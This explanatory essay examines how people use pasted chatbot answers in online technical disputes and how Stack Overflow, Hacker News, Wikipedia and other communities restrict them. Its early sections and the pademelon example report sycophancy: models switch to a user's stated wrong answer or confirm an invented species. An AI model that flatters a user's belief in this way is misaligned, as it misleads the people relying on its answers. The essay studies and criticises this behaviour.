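# Chatbot answers as evidence in online technical arguments

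## What a pasted chatbot answer is, and how sites settled arguments before it

People who argue about technical questions online often support their side with a pasted chatbot answer, which is chatbot output copied into a public discussion, with or without acknowledgment. A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation. It uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to a user's prompt. People began pasting chatbot answers at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the practice soon reached programming forums, question-and-answer sites and the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles.

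People have disagreed about such text ever since. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned it within days. Some people think readers should judge a text by its content, regardless of who or what wrote it. Others think a poster may use a chatbot after checking and labelling the output. Some users, especially on the social network X, even ask a chatbot to decide the argument.

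A chatbot's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers argue that a model learns to imitate its training text in the first stage of training, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it can learn. Its rate of invention on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the text. Later, developers compare models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits doubt. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger, mathematical result, that no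 LLM can avoid hallucination on every possible input. That result does not predict how a model will do on any particular question.

A second source of error is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to want or believe. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, gave three small open models multiple-choice science questions, then repeated each question with a line such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. In their illustration, the model correctly picks helium, then switches to hydrogen when the user suggests it. The researchers kept only questions on which the model switched, so their work explains how models switch, but not how often. They traced the effect of the user's opinion to a small set of components that act before the model retrieves its answer. Disabling those components removed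 most of the effect and barely changed the model's accuracy on questions without a stated opinion.

The wording of a prompt can change a chatbot's answer, so two people on opposite sides of an argument can each get its support. Wording matters even where no fact is at stake. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put twenty personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models. Nearly every model agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?", and 105 of them agreed more once the user had announced a settled choice. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) reports that models often reversed their verdict on whether the same piece of code showed signs of poor design when the prompt contained a misleading hint. In *BrokenMath* (2025), researchers told a small, weak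 model to prove false mathematical statements, and it tried; when they told it to prove the opposite, it tried that too.

### Four ways a chatbot enters a thread

The plainest way to use a chatbot's answer in an argument is to quote the chatbot by name as proof, as in "ChatGPT says it's safe." Readers know where the claim came from, because the poster offers its origin as the reason to believe it. The unsigned web page Stop Citing AI's *But ChatGPT Said…* addresses people who do this, and describes a chatbot's reply as "a common combination of words, not a fact". That description oversimplifies how chatbots work. Many now search the web or run code before they reply, and Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. But the page's objection holds however chatbots work, because a poster who writes only "ChatGPT says" names a source without giving any reasons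 for the claim.

Other posters paste the text as their own. Readers see a confidently worded paragraph under a person's username and trust it as if that person had thought about the matter. They may find out otherwise only when they ask a follow-up question and the poster cannot answer it or pastes in another paragraph.

Using a chatbot to polish one's own words differs from pasting its answer. The poster already has the claim and the evidence, wants help with grammar, translation or length, and is responsible for the content. The distinction isn't always clear, though, because a chatbot asked to "make this clearer" can add a reason or drop an important caveat, and a hurried poster may not notice.

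Finally, a user can summon a bot into the thread. On X, anyone can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in a reply, and the bot posts its answer under its own account. Readers can see the question as well as the answer, and can ask their own questions underneath. But no person posts the answer. Someone who pastes a chatbot's text could at least vouch for it, by saying that they have checked it and take responsibility for it, while a user who tags a bot doesn't commit to anything.

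### What counted as proof before 2022

Programming forums had no formal rules of evidence, but posters had two habits for settling arguments. One was to run the code. In *Playing with Atomicity and the volatile modifier* (2004), a programmer wrote a short test to find out what `volatile` did, a keyword that Java programmers attach to a variable that several parts of a program use at once. He described the set-up and posted the totals, so anyone who doubted them could repeat the test. The other habit was to appeal to people with a record in the subject. In *volatile - it just ain't what it used to be*, a forum poster supports a claim about the same keyword in another language, C++, by quoting the textbook of Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed that language.

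Posters questioned claims even when they came from experts. On a forum run by the chip maker Intel, a user named chris, in *Volatile Worthless or Not*, challenged the specialist Arch Robinson, who had called the `volatile` keyword almost worthless for parallel programming. A reply explained that Robinson meant the keyword as the C++ standard defines it. Posters could examine a claim this way because they knew who had made it and in what context. Hacker News and Reddit, which host discussions of links and posts, added votes that move a comment up or down the page, but whoever happened to take part still judged the claims.

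Stack Overflow has built-in ways to judge answers. The person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted to show that it solved the problem. Readers vote each answer up or down, which *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) describes as a form of peer review. Other users can point out mistakes in comments under an answer. Under *Why is i++ not atomic?* (2014), a question about Java counters, one commenter linked to three other explanations and another asked a user to justify a doubtful claim about Java's own safe counter.

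Users can also correct the answer itself. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) explains that users with more than 2,000 reputation points, earned mainly through other people's votes, may edit anyone's post, while the rest propose edits for review. The site keeps every version, with the date and the editor's name. But corrections could take years. In one example from the paper, an answer from January 2011 recommended a Python module. A comment in December 2018 pointed out that Python 3 had deprecated the module and named its replacement, but the answer didn't change until September 2022. An earlier study cited in the paper found that only about one comment in twenty led to an edit. Acceptance has limits too, since it records the judgment of one person, who needed to ask the question.

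Wikipedia's editors argue instead about what an article may state. Their central rule, verifiability, requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source, which in practice means one with a reputation for checking facts. The editor who wants the claim in the article must provide the source. Another rule excludes original research, so an editor who runs a test at home cannot cite the result, however convincing it would be on a programming forum. A Stack Overflow answer generally isn't an acceptable source either, because anyone can write one. An expert's personal blog may be acceptable if other publishers have already published the expert's work in that field. When editors disagree, they look for consensus on the talk page, where they are supposed to weigh arguments against the site's policies rather than count votes. If two editors still can't agree, they can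 ask for a third opinion or invite the wider community to comment.

### A constructed dispute about a Java counter

In this invented example, two programmers, Dana and Milo, are arguing on a forum about a Java program that counts events. A Java program can run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share variables. Dana has declared the counter as a `volatile int`, which guarantees that once one thread has written a new value, any thread that reads the variable afterwards gets that value or a later one. Dana claims that two threads can now both run `count++`, which adds one to the counter, without further precautions.

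Milo is right to disagree. The instruction `count++` takes three steps, though it looks like one. It reads the value, adds one, and writes the result. If the counter is at 5, both threads can read 5, compute 6, and write 6. The counter then goes up by only one after two additions, which programmers call a lost update.

Milo could cite the Java language specification, which defines what Java programs may do. Oracle's *Chapter 17. Threads and Locks* lists a volatile read and a volatile write as separate actions. It also warns that errors remain possible when a group of operations needs to be atomic but is not. A group is atomic if nothing can come between its parts. Readers can compare the chapter with Milo's claim, but they must work out for themselves that `count++` needs one action of each kind and that nothing in the chapter joins the two. Oracle's Java tutorials are more direct and give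 the increment as an example of an action that is not atomic.

The specification has also contained mistakes, and people are publicly accountable for them. In December 1999 someone reported that two sentences in its passage on volatile variables contradicted each other. The report, OpenJDK's *JLS 8.3.1.4* (1999), is still public and lists Gilad Bracha as the person responsible for dealing with it. By 2007 the first of the two sentences had new wording.

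Or Milo could post a test:

```java
public class Counter {
    static volatile int count = 0;

    public static void main(String[] args) throws InterruptedException {
        Runnable add = () -> {
            for (int i = 0; i < 1_000_000; i++) count++;
        };
        Thread a = new Thread(add);
        Thread b = new Thread(add);
        a.start(); b.start();
        a.join();  b.join();
        System.out.println(count);
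    }
}
```

Two threads each add 1,000,000 to the counter, so the total should be 2,000,000. On a computer with several processor cores, the total typically falls well short and differs on each run. Brooker (2012), in *Java’s Atomic and volatile, under the hood on x86*, ran a similar program in which three threads each added 5,000,000. The total was 5,191,650 instead of 15,000,000. With `AtomicInteger`, the class Java provides for counting safely across threads, the total was correct.

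A reader who doubts Milo can run the test in a minute with Java installed. Anyone can find a flaw in the test by reading the code, so Milo's honesty hardly matters. But the test can't prove that the code is safe. In repeated trials, Aleksey Shipilёv, an engineer who has written at length about how Java handles shared memory, had two threads each add one to a fresh volatile variable. An update went missing in about 1.5 million of some 57 million trials. Shipilёv adds that the increment would not have been safe even if no updates had gone missing, because tests of this kind can only show that something sometimes fails. If Dana had run the program on an old single-core machine and posted a perfect 2,000,000, it would have proved very little.

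An expert can supply the reasoning that a test leaves out. *Volatile Does Not Mean Atomic!* (Manson, 2007) sets out the three operations step by step. Readers can check those steps, and they can check Jeremy Manson's expertise, since he wrote his doctoral dissertation, *The Java Memory Model* (2004), on the same subject. They can also see how he answered an objection. In the comments, a reader called Jonathan quoted the specification's passage on volatile variables, the same one that had prompted the 1999 report, and suggested that it contradicted the post. Manson replied that Jonathan had misread the passage, which concerns the order in which one thread's updates to two variables become visible, not what happens when two threads update the same variable at once.

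So readers have to interpret a specification, and an honest reader can quote it in support of the wrong side. Experts also make mistakes. In the transcript of a talk on Java's memory rules, Shipilёv warns that parts may be incorrect, admits to having misunderstood the subject more than once, calls the specification the only true source and asks readers to report errors. Mistakes hurt the reputation of an expert who posts under a known name, and the expert can correct them publicly.

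Dana's only support is the line "ChatGPT says it is safe." A good chatbot in 2026 would very probably get this old textbook question right, but Dana may have prompted a yes by typing something like "I've made the counter volatile, so it's thread-safe now. Can you confirm?" Readers can't see the prompt or the rest of the conversation, and Dana hasn't said which version of ChatGPT it was. They can ask a chatbot themselves, but if its reply differs, they have no way to choose between the two. If Dana had pasted the whole answer, they could have followed its reasoning and found the step that goes from "every thread reads the latest value", which is true, to "no update is lost", which is false. To be sure of the mistake, they would still need the specification or the test. Readers would have the same problem if Milo had written "ChatGPT says it is unsafe", because they couldn't tell from that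 line that the claim was true.

OpenAI has long displayed a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and nobody at the company has read this reply. The model has no reputation in the thread to lose. Someone like Jonathan cannot post an objection under a private conversation, and the next person who asks will not see a correction that Dana types there. That leaves Dana to answer for the error, but Dana has only reported what the chatbot wrote and has not claimed to have checked it.

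## The case for banning chatbot text

Supporters favour a ban by origin, a rule that excludes text because a model wrote it, whatever its quality. They would delete Dana's line about the counter, and Milo's too if Milo had argued the same way. Such a rule now exists on several sites where programmers and editors argue.

### Stack Overflow's ban

OpenAI released ChatGPT on Wednesday, 30 November 2022. The following Monday, the moderators who happened to be on Stack Overflow announced a ban on chatbot text, after consulting the company that runs the site. Their announcement, *Policy*, is still in force and now includes a short history of that weekend. The moderators called the ban temporary because they felt that a few volunteers had no right to impose a permanent rule on everyone, but they thought they had a duty to keep the site working while its users discussed the ban.

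Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers mainly because too few of them were correct. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quoted their explanation at the time, which said that posting these answers harmed the site and the people who came to it for help. People had posted wrong answers on Stack Overflow for years without a ban on them as a class, but the moderators gave several reasons why ChatGPT's were worse. They looked as if they might be good and took almost no work to produce, and many of the people who posted them lacked the expertise or the patience to check them. Thousands arrived, and recognizing a bad one often took a careful reading by someone who knew the subject well, so the volunteers who normally weed out poor posts could not keep up.

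The moderators therefore decided to act against users rather than judge posts one at a time. This is why, under the harshest part of the rule, they sanction anyone they believe has posted generated text, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

In 2022 the moderators' rule covered answers created by ChatGPT. By July 2026 it covered all content from any generative AI tool, everywhere on the site except what users write about themselves in their profiles. It also forbids users to have a chatbot reword an answer they wrote themselves. According to the article on generative AI in Stack Overflow's Help Center, moderators will probably delete the text, and the poster loses any reputation points it earned. Moderators may also issue a warning, or suspend a user who keeps doing it.

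The announcement has a score of more than 5,400, and the moderators cite the voting as evidence of overwhelming consensus. They deleted over 300 comments and locked the page because users kept arguing there. The company lets each site in its network choose its own policy. Where a site permits generated text, posters must credit the tool, because the company does not count such text as the poster's own work.

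### Seconds to post, minutes to check

On the day of the ban, a user replying to Stack Overflow's announcement wrote that creating a plausible answer with a chatbot takes a few seconds, while the person who asked the question needs minutes to read, understand and test it. Every other reader who wants to vote on it honestly needs minutes too.

The user proposed limiting how quickly people could post answers. At the time, a newcomer with fewer than 125 reputation points had to wait three minutes between answers, which allowed twenty an hour. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, one newcomer could create more than three hours of work for other people every hour. Within days the company raised the wait to thirty minutes, which reduces that work to twenty minutes. But the longer wait did not apply to established users, and another commenter had seen people who used to answer only occasionally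 post more than fifty answers in less than a day. Others objected that users might not spend the wait checking anything.

Refuting an answer usually takes longer than checking it. In the dispute about the Java counter, Dana made her claim in one line, but to refute it Milo needed a test program, a passage from the specification and an explanation of why the passage applied.

Readers used to be able to judge quickly which answers were worth their effort. One commenter under the ban pointed out that poor answers from people are usually easy to recognise, because they lack explanations or are badly written. A chatbot explains everything fluently, including its mistakes. Dan Brooks (2026) describes the same loss outside programming, where a long message used to show that somebody had spent time on it. Brooks's friend, a tutor, sends parents a weekly progress update, and one parent replied with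 3,000 words that bore all the marks of ChatGPT, with section headings and the son's name in bold at each mention. Brooks considers this bad manners, because the sender saves work by making the reader do more.

In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a debate on the Python programming language's forum, a user warned that people and bots could post generated answers to build a reputation on a site and later use it to send spam.

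Better models weaken the effort argument without removing it. Suppose again that checking an answer takes ten minutes. If half of all pasted answers are wrong, readers find one error for every 20 minutes of checking. If one in twenty is wrong, each error takes 200 minutes to find, so rarer errors are harder to catch. Most readers would then sensibly stop checking and accept the occasional mistake. Wikipedia's editors are less willing to do so. In *Large language models*, a page that explains the site's norms, they argue that text which is 90 per cent right and 10 per cent false is still a huge problem in an encyclopedia.

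The effort argument doesn't apply to a poster who spent an hour testing a chatbot's answer before posting it. Stack Overflow's ban still covers that poster, because moderators can't tell from the text whether someone tested it.

### The asker could have consulted a chatbot alone

In its Help Center, Stack Overflow adds that people who want a chatbot's answer can easily get one, and may have tried already, so it makes no sense to give them another. A user commenting on the ban in January 2023 likewise wrote that those who wanted such answers were "still free to ask ChatGPT themselves".

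The argument was weaker when the ban began than it is now, because ChatGPT was five days old and many people on the site had presumably never tried it. A pasted answer could give them information they had no other way of getting. In February 2025, members of MetaFilter, a community site where people share links and ask each other for advice, debated a ban in *the case for banning chatgp* (2025). One of them, skynxnex, compared a pasted answer to the top few results of a Google search and argued that by then everybody could be assumed to know about chatbots.

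The same comparison came up on Hacker News in December 2025, when embedding-shape asked in an *Ask HN* post whether the site should forbid replies of the form "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said". The user flkiwi answered, "If I wanted to run a web search, I would have done so". Another user, pyrale, thought the comparison was too kind, because someone who pastes a chatbot's reply has typically taken the first result and looked no further. When someone objected that people who ask questions are often lazy, MarkusQ replied that they may have avoided chatbots on purpose, and that a map to the nearest McDonald's is not much help to someone who asks how to make French fries.

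Some users disagree that everyone can get the same answer. On MetaFilter, CtrlAltD wanted to allow generated answers as long as the poster included the prompt, because a chatbot becomes more useful as people learn to write better prompts. Another member, mittens, accepted that a chatbot is useful within a longer process of refining the prompt, verifying the result and finding other sources, but thought the person answering should do that work. He or she compared leaving it to the asker to suggesting a wander around a library to someone trying to identify a half-remembered science fiction novel. Here mittens concedes a good deal, because the asker could not have got an answer refined and checked in this way in ten seconds.

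The argument also applies better to answering questions than to disputes. Dana is trying to win rather than help someone who asked for help. Milo gains nothing from being able to consult ChatGPT too, except perhaps a reply that supports Milo's side.

### Nobody to question, and nothing to cite

People who ask on Stack Overflow expect an answer "authored and vetted by a human", according to the Help Center. Supporters of a ban value the vetting because it gives readers someone to question. Wikipedia's editors take a stronger position on their talk pages, where they consider a comment useless if it does not represent "an actual person's thoughts". They settle disputes by trying to persuade one another. If one editor pastes a generated objection and answers replies with more generated text, nobody in the discussion holds the view that the others are trying to change. In the Hacker News debate,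 TomasBM argued that a person who leaves all the thinking to a model has nothing of their own to contribute.

This argument applies to text that nobody has checked, but not to a generated answer that the poster has checked line by line and is ready to defend, because readers can then question the poster.

Supporters also object to citing chatbot replies as sources, and Wikipedia has the strictest rule on this. Its editors cannot cite a model's output for a claim in an article unless a reliable outlet with rigorous oversight has published the text and evidently checked its accuracy. Unlike a published source, which reads the same for everyone, a chatbot's reply depends on the prompt. On the day Stack Overflow banned generated answers, a user asked ChatGPT why the site should ban them and then why it should allow them, and it gave reasons for both. Another user noticed that it mentioned inaccuracy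 both times.

A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood supplied in the prompt. Wikipedia editors told Google's chatbot Gemini that visitors could see greater-toothed pademelons, a species that does not exist, in wildlife preserves in Queensland. Gemini confirmed this and added that the animals were shy and nocturnal, and that a visitor might hear them rustling in the bushes at night. The editors traced these details to an Australian Museum article about a different species of pademelon, a small relative of the kangaroo, so the article did not support Gemini's claims.

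A citation in the reply may not help. Stack Overflow warns that the sources a tool lists may be irrelevant or may not exist. It also says that crediting the tool does not fix this, because the tool is not the original source of the knowledge.

Many chatbots now search the web and link to the pages they used, which partly answers the objection. But if a linked page supports the claim, the poster can read that page and cite it directly, so readers do not need to trust the chatbot that helped find it. Even Wikipedia's editors permit models for some work around an article, such as spotting repetition or contradictions, as long as a person judges the suggestions.

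### People come to talk to people

The Hacker News moderator dang wrote around August 2025 that the site, which the start-up investor Y Combinator runs, had never allowed generated comments. He linked to a post of his from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. He was reluctant to add the rule to the site's written guidelines because he thought that it arguably followed from the existing ones, that the subject was changing fast, and that users were handling it well on their own.

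In the December 2025 thread, tptacek, a long-standing user, explained that Hacker News works like a common law system, with the moderators' past comments as precedents. He warned that people quibble over every word of a written rule. Another user, embedding-shape, replied that newcomers could not know about the unwritten rule until they broke it or saw someone else break it.

In March 2026 the Hacker News moderators put the rule in writing: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." Within about a day, the thread announcing it, usefulposter's *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, had more than 4,000 points and 1,500 comments. The guidelines set no penalty for breaking the rule, but in practice users vote such comments down and can flag the worst for the moderators.

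The rule on edited comments surprised people who use a chatbot only to fix their English. dang, who moderates Hacker News, said the rule was there to protect these users. He had seen many people attacked for correcting their grammar with ChatGPT, and he didn't want others, such as people worried about their English, to suffer for trying to improve their writing. He also mentioned disabled users. He promised to apply the rule cautiously and said the site deliberately keeps its rules imprecise.

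The ban protects vulnerable users in an odd way, by asking them rather than their attackers to change. Its limits are also unclear. A user called edanm asked whether getting synonyms for a word from a chatbot would count. But dang's reason would apply even to a chatbot that never made a mistake.

The MetaFilter community gave the same reason in a debate in February 2025. The site's existing rules contradicted each other. The FAQ discouraged unlabelled generated text, but its next sentence ruled out posting a model's output in a discussion at all. The policy for Ask MetaFilter, the question section, said moderators would probably remove generated text except in rare cases, yet a staff member had understood that labelled answers were fine. The member who started the thread proposed banning all generated text, labelled or not.

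Most people who replied that day agreed, at least for Ask MetaFilter. Members can mark comments as favourites, which gives a rough idea of opinion. A retired member of staff, jessamyn, proposed disallowing generated posts and answers except where a question asks for them or a post is about models, and that proposal had 46 favourites. CtrlAltD's suggestion to allow generated answers if they included their prompts had three. People who take part in a thread about a ban aren't a fair sample of a site, but the staff member who had thought labelled answers were acceptable also came to support a ban in the question section. The main doubts were about enforcement. saeculorum expected long arguments over who had used a chatbot, and surlyben wondered why anyone would admit to it.

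Jeanne, whose comment had 35 favourites, gave the simplest reason: "I want people's relevant personal experiences." Some questions can only be answered from experience. For example, a programmer might ask whether anyone has run a particular database with a billion records, and what broke. A model can list what often breaks in such systems, but it has not run the database. A poster who passes off that list as experience is making a false claim, even if every item on the list is true.

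### How Wikipedia shifted the burden of proof

Wikipedia's rule for discussions, which is separate from its rules for articles, covers comments that a model has obviously generated but not those it has merely refined. Editors debated the rule around January 2025, and Bjork-James (2026) quotes it in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. Editors may strike out a generated comment or hide it behind a click. Generated comments may also lead to the early closure of a formal discussion that is irrelevant or disruptive. According to Wikipedia's explanatory page, repeatedly posting generated comments is disruptive and may lead to a block or a ban.

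Editors whose first language isn't English may check a comment's grammar with a chatbot, an exemption that makes this rule milder than those of Stack Overflow and Hacker News. The page still recommends a word processor, or a translation tool for those who need one, because a chatbot may change the comment's meaning.

The editors have gone much further with articles. They had always required anyone who adds a claim to provide a source, but an editor who wanted to remove a sourced paragraph was normally expected to explain what was wrong with it, for example that a cited book did not support the sentence. Editors can now remove text because a model wrote it, without identifying a particular false or biased statement, provided they are certain, or nearly certain, of its origin. They presume the text is unsuitable, and anyone who adds it or puts it back must show that it complies with the site's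 policies.

A model can write an invented paragraph about a dam, with six references, in under a minute, while looking up all six might take an hour. Under the ordinary rules, an editor who doubted the paragraph would have to check them. The presumption against chatbot text applies the effort argument by making whoever wants to keep the paragraph do the checking instead.

The presumption depends on knowing where the text came from. The editors admit in a footnote that very often they don't know, but they say there are still many cases in which they do, such as when an editor has created a large number of articles and, when asked, says that a model wrote them.

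Wikipedia's rules on articles tightened in steps. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported a rule that lets administrators delete some generated articles without the usual discussion. An editor quoted in the report worried that people could produce bogus text faster than others could delete it. The rule applies only to pages with signs that any reasonable reviewer would have removed, such as a chatbot's message to its user or references that do not exist, so someone still has to find a fault before a page can be deleted this way.

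In March 2026 Wikipedia editors adopted a wider ban. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The earlier guideline covered only new articles that a model wrote from scratch. The new one, *Writing articles with large language models*, also forbids using a model to add to or rewrite existing articles. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, and accept some after reviewing them, if the model adds no content of its own. They can now remove generated text without first finding an invented reference in it.

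The presumption went furthest in Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, a guideline by June 2026. It lets editors undo a whole series of one person's contributions without reviewing each one. The contributor must have been blocked for using AI, become inactive, or agreed to the clean-up, or other editors must have agreed to it in a discussion about the contributor. The contributions must also match, in timing and pattern, edits that a model very probably wrote. If the person is the only significant author of an article, editors can propose deleting it, and an administrator may delete it after five days if nobody has objected.

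Some good paragraphs will be deleted this way. But Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, and any editor can restore the text by taking responsibility for it. That means reading all of it, checking that the sources are reliable and support its claims, and rewriting it where necessary. Deleted articles can be restored on the same terms. Wikipedia is more lenient here than Stack Overflow, which doesn't allow a generated answer even if the poster proves it right.

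### Why the reasons changed

The moderators' statement that "these answers are usually wrong" was a judgment about the models of December 2022. They published no error rate with it, and their announcement, since expanded to cover more tools, still contained the sentence in July 2026. In October 2025, the policy of MathOverflow, a question site for research mathematicians, similarly stated that AI "currently" could not consistently answer the kind of question asked there. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so that reason no longer holds. The policy also asks users to post only mathematics that they are capable of providing themselves, a request that holds up better.

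Most of the newer rules are based more on a preference for human writing than on concerns about accuracy. The line in the Hacker News guidelines doesn't mention accuracy. Barkeep49, an influential Wikipedia editor, welcomed the March 2026 ban, telling Adair that it matters to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans". On MetaFilter, ClarissaWAM suggested advertising the site as free of chatbot text to attract new members.

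The shift in argument from accuracy to human company partly reflects the different purposes of the sites. Stack Overflow is a store of answers, so its moderators began with whether the answers worked. Hacker News had excluded generated comments since before ChatGPT existed, and never needed to claim that they were wrong. Still, improvements in the models were bound to weaken the accuracy argument, but not the wish for human company. Chess similarly treats consulting a computer during a game as cheating, even though computers have played better than any person for decades.

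A preference for human-written comments needs less proof than a claim about error rates. Members of a site can decide what it is for, and people who want something else can go elsewhere. But the preference does not show who is right in a technical dispute. A ban based on it would exclude correct generated comments and admit mistaken human ones, which may be acceptable for a site devoted to conversation.

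A ban is harder to justify on Stack Overflow. The site's advice to people who write answers stresses that the person who asked needs a correct one, and a programmer whose software has just failed probably doesn't mind who or what explains the fault. The company now offers visitors a chatbot, AI Assist, which doesn't break the ban because the ban covers only what users post. If a model's answers become more reliable than a typical volunteer's, the moderators will need a different reason for the ban from the one they first gave. They could still argue that the asker can get such an answer directly from a chatbot, and that no one on the site has checked it.

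## The case for judging the content, whoever wrote it

Opponents of bans based on who wrote an answer argue that a claim is true or false whoever makes it. For example, two threads that run `count++` on a volatile variable can lose updates whether Milo, Jeremy Manson or ChatGPT points it out. A reader who rejects a claim only because a chatbot wrote it commits the genetic fallacy, accepting or dismissing a claim because of where it came from.

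The same principle counts against Dana. In writing "ChatGPT says it is safe," Dana gives the claim's origin as the reason to accept it, so people who judge content regardless of its author can reject that argument without banning chatbot answers.

Who wrote a claim matters when readers have to take the author's word for it. If a poster reports that a database lost data last night, readers can rely only on the poster's honesty, and they can disregard the report if they learn that a model made it up. So the principle of judging the content, whoever wrote it, applies only to claims that come with evidence or an argument.

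### The village pump debate of January 2025

In January 2025, Wikipedia's editors debated whether to disregard comments that a chatbot had written. They held the debate at the village pump, where they discuss the site's policies.

An editor called Thryduulf asked why a comment's origin matters if its point is good. Suppose a generated comment in a debate about deleting an article mentions a book that covers the subject at length. Any editor can look the book up. If the editors strike out the comment unread, they may delete an article that the book would have saved.

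Thryduulf also warned of false accusations. Editors often have to guess from a comment's style whether a model wrote it, so someone who writes stiff, formal English may be suspected of using one and has no easy way to prove otherwise.

Photos of Japan, another editor, replied that generated posts take much more effort to refute than to make, and that arguing with a model exhausts people. Stack Overflow's moderators had already made the first point. The second matters more on Wikipedia, where editors settle disputes by discussion. Someone who pastes every objection into a chatbot can keep answering at length for as long as they like, while the other editors have limited time and energy. An editor who gives up first may seem to have lost, even with the better argument.

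This reply doesn't answer Thryduulf's question about a single comment that makes a good point. Photos of Japan described what happens to a discussion when many generated comments arrive, most of them presumably not as good. The reply also doesn't deal with false accusations, because an editor who is tired of generated text still has to guess who produced it.

Thryduulf's question also leaves out the work of checking. Nobody knows that a comment makes a good point until somebody has read and checked it, and the editors disagreed about who should have to do that.

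The rule that came out of the debate covers only comments that a model obviously generated, which should reduce false accusations. Even if a comment is removed, an editor can preserve a good point by looking up the book and mentioning it in their own words, but only if they have read the comment.

### Writers working in a second language

People who write in a second language have more to lose from a ban, because a chatbot can help them more. This came up in July 2026 among the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, after Peyton Jones (2026), a leading GHC developer, circulated a draft policy on LLMs with a strong preference for code and documentation written by people.

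The next day Moritz Angermann objected that the draft ignored people who speak English as a second language. He wrote that he would be very happy for contributors to use an LLM to make their documentation clearer and more idiomatic. Jeltsch (2026) replied that people who delegate this work don't train themselves to write better. Angermann (2026) called that gatekeeping and compared it to telling people not to travel by car until they had learned to ride a horse properly. Jeltsch then left the argument, complaining that Angermann had misrepresented him. Angermann replied sarcastically that perhaps he should have used a tool to write something coherent, but supposed he must not, because he needed the training.

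Jeltsch's argument was about what is good for the writer. That's a weak reason to restrict other adults, and readers can't use it to judge whether the documentation is good.

On 21 July Peyton Jones posted a revised draft that no longer stated a preference for human writing, and another developer, who signed as Tom, objected. Tom said that when a person writes a strange sentence, a reader may spend a long time working out who has misunderstood whom, and then try to clear up the misunderstanding. If a model produced the sentence, "representing nothing that ever resided in any person's mind", Tom argued, the reader has wasted that effort, as if they had written a long reply to spam.

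Angermann agreed that relaying a chatbot's messages is inauthentic, but said he had used a tool to change one word of the email he was writing, without saying which. He speaks three or four languages on a normal day, doesn't think in English, and sometimes knows a word only in another language. He couldn't see why using a tool to find a word should stop him thinking about his readers.

Tom had also complained about repeatedly reading the same points padded out by an LLM, and mentioned one email of 792 words. He feared that people who favoured LLMs would drown out the others by word count, as Photos of Japan had feared on Wikipedia. Angermann asked whether Tom meant his emails. In the same thread Semen Trygubenko, who develops scientific software, proposed that everyone should be concise and avoid repeating points, whether or not they use a machine. Such a rule would limit readers' exhaustion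 without anyone having to guess where a text came from, but it wouldn't stop a short comment with an invented source.

The two sides moved closer. Tom (2026) conceded that using an LLM doesn't necessarily make a contribution worse, and suggested that a tiny change made for clarity might not need a declaration. On 28 July, Angermann's *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs* set out a position he shared with Julian Ospald, whose views had been far from his. They wanted the project to judge contributions on their merits, but also to require a label on generated content. They considered it inappropriate to feed someone's email into an LLM to generate an answer, so Angermann, who had defended these tools throughout, accepted that it matters in a conversation whether a person wrote the reply.

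Users of another programming language, Julia, had a similar dispute in *Non-native English speakers and the use of language assistance*. One of them spent a couple of hours on a policy proposal, polished it with AI and disclosed this. The user was then told to refrain from using AI in the discussion, and argued that a community can't invite the whole world, demand precise legal arguments in English and also forbid help with the language. Others answered that nobody minded translation, which the forum's guidelines allow. They had objected to a later reply, written within ten minutes, that didn't address the point raised.

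The user also suggested that people could post the original in their own language beside an English translation, and treat the original as authoritative. Readers who suspected that a model had added an argument could then compare the two versions.

The second-language argument is a good one for letting people use a model to express what they already think, but it doesn't apply to Dana, who took the claim itself from a chatbot.

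### Claims that check themselves

Readers can check some claims without trusting anyone. Milo's test program would still print a total below 2,000,000 on an ordinary computer if a chatbot had written it, and readers would learn just as much from it. A program can delete files, so readers should read unfamiliar code before running it, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

Some software projects have adopted this view as policy. In *AI disclosure*, a discussion among people who write internet standards, one participant described how the developers of FRR, a collection of open-source programs that direct network traffic, had dealt with AI tools. They review every code change before accepting it, and they decided that the use of AI shouldn't affect the outcome, since a change is either good enough or it isn't.

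Mathematicians can go further with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean in which they write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced that Claude, the company's model, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Claude's version has 13 million lines, which no one is likely to read, but people can trust it because a computer has checked every line.

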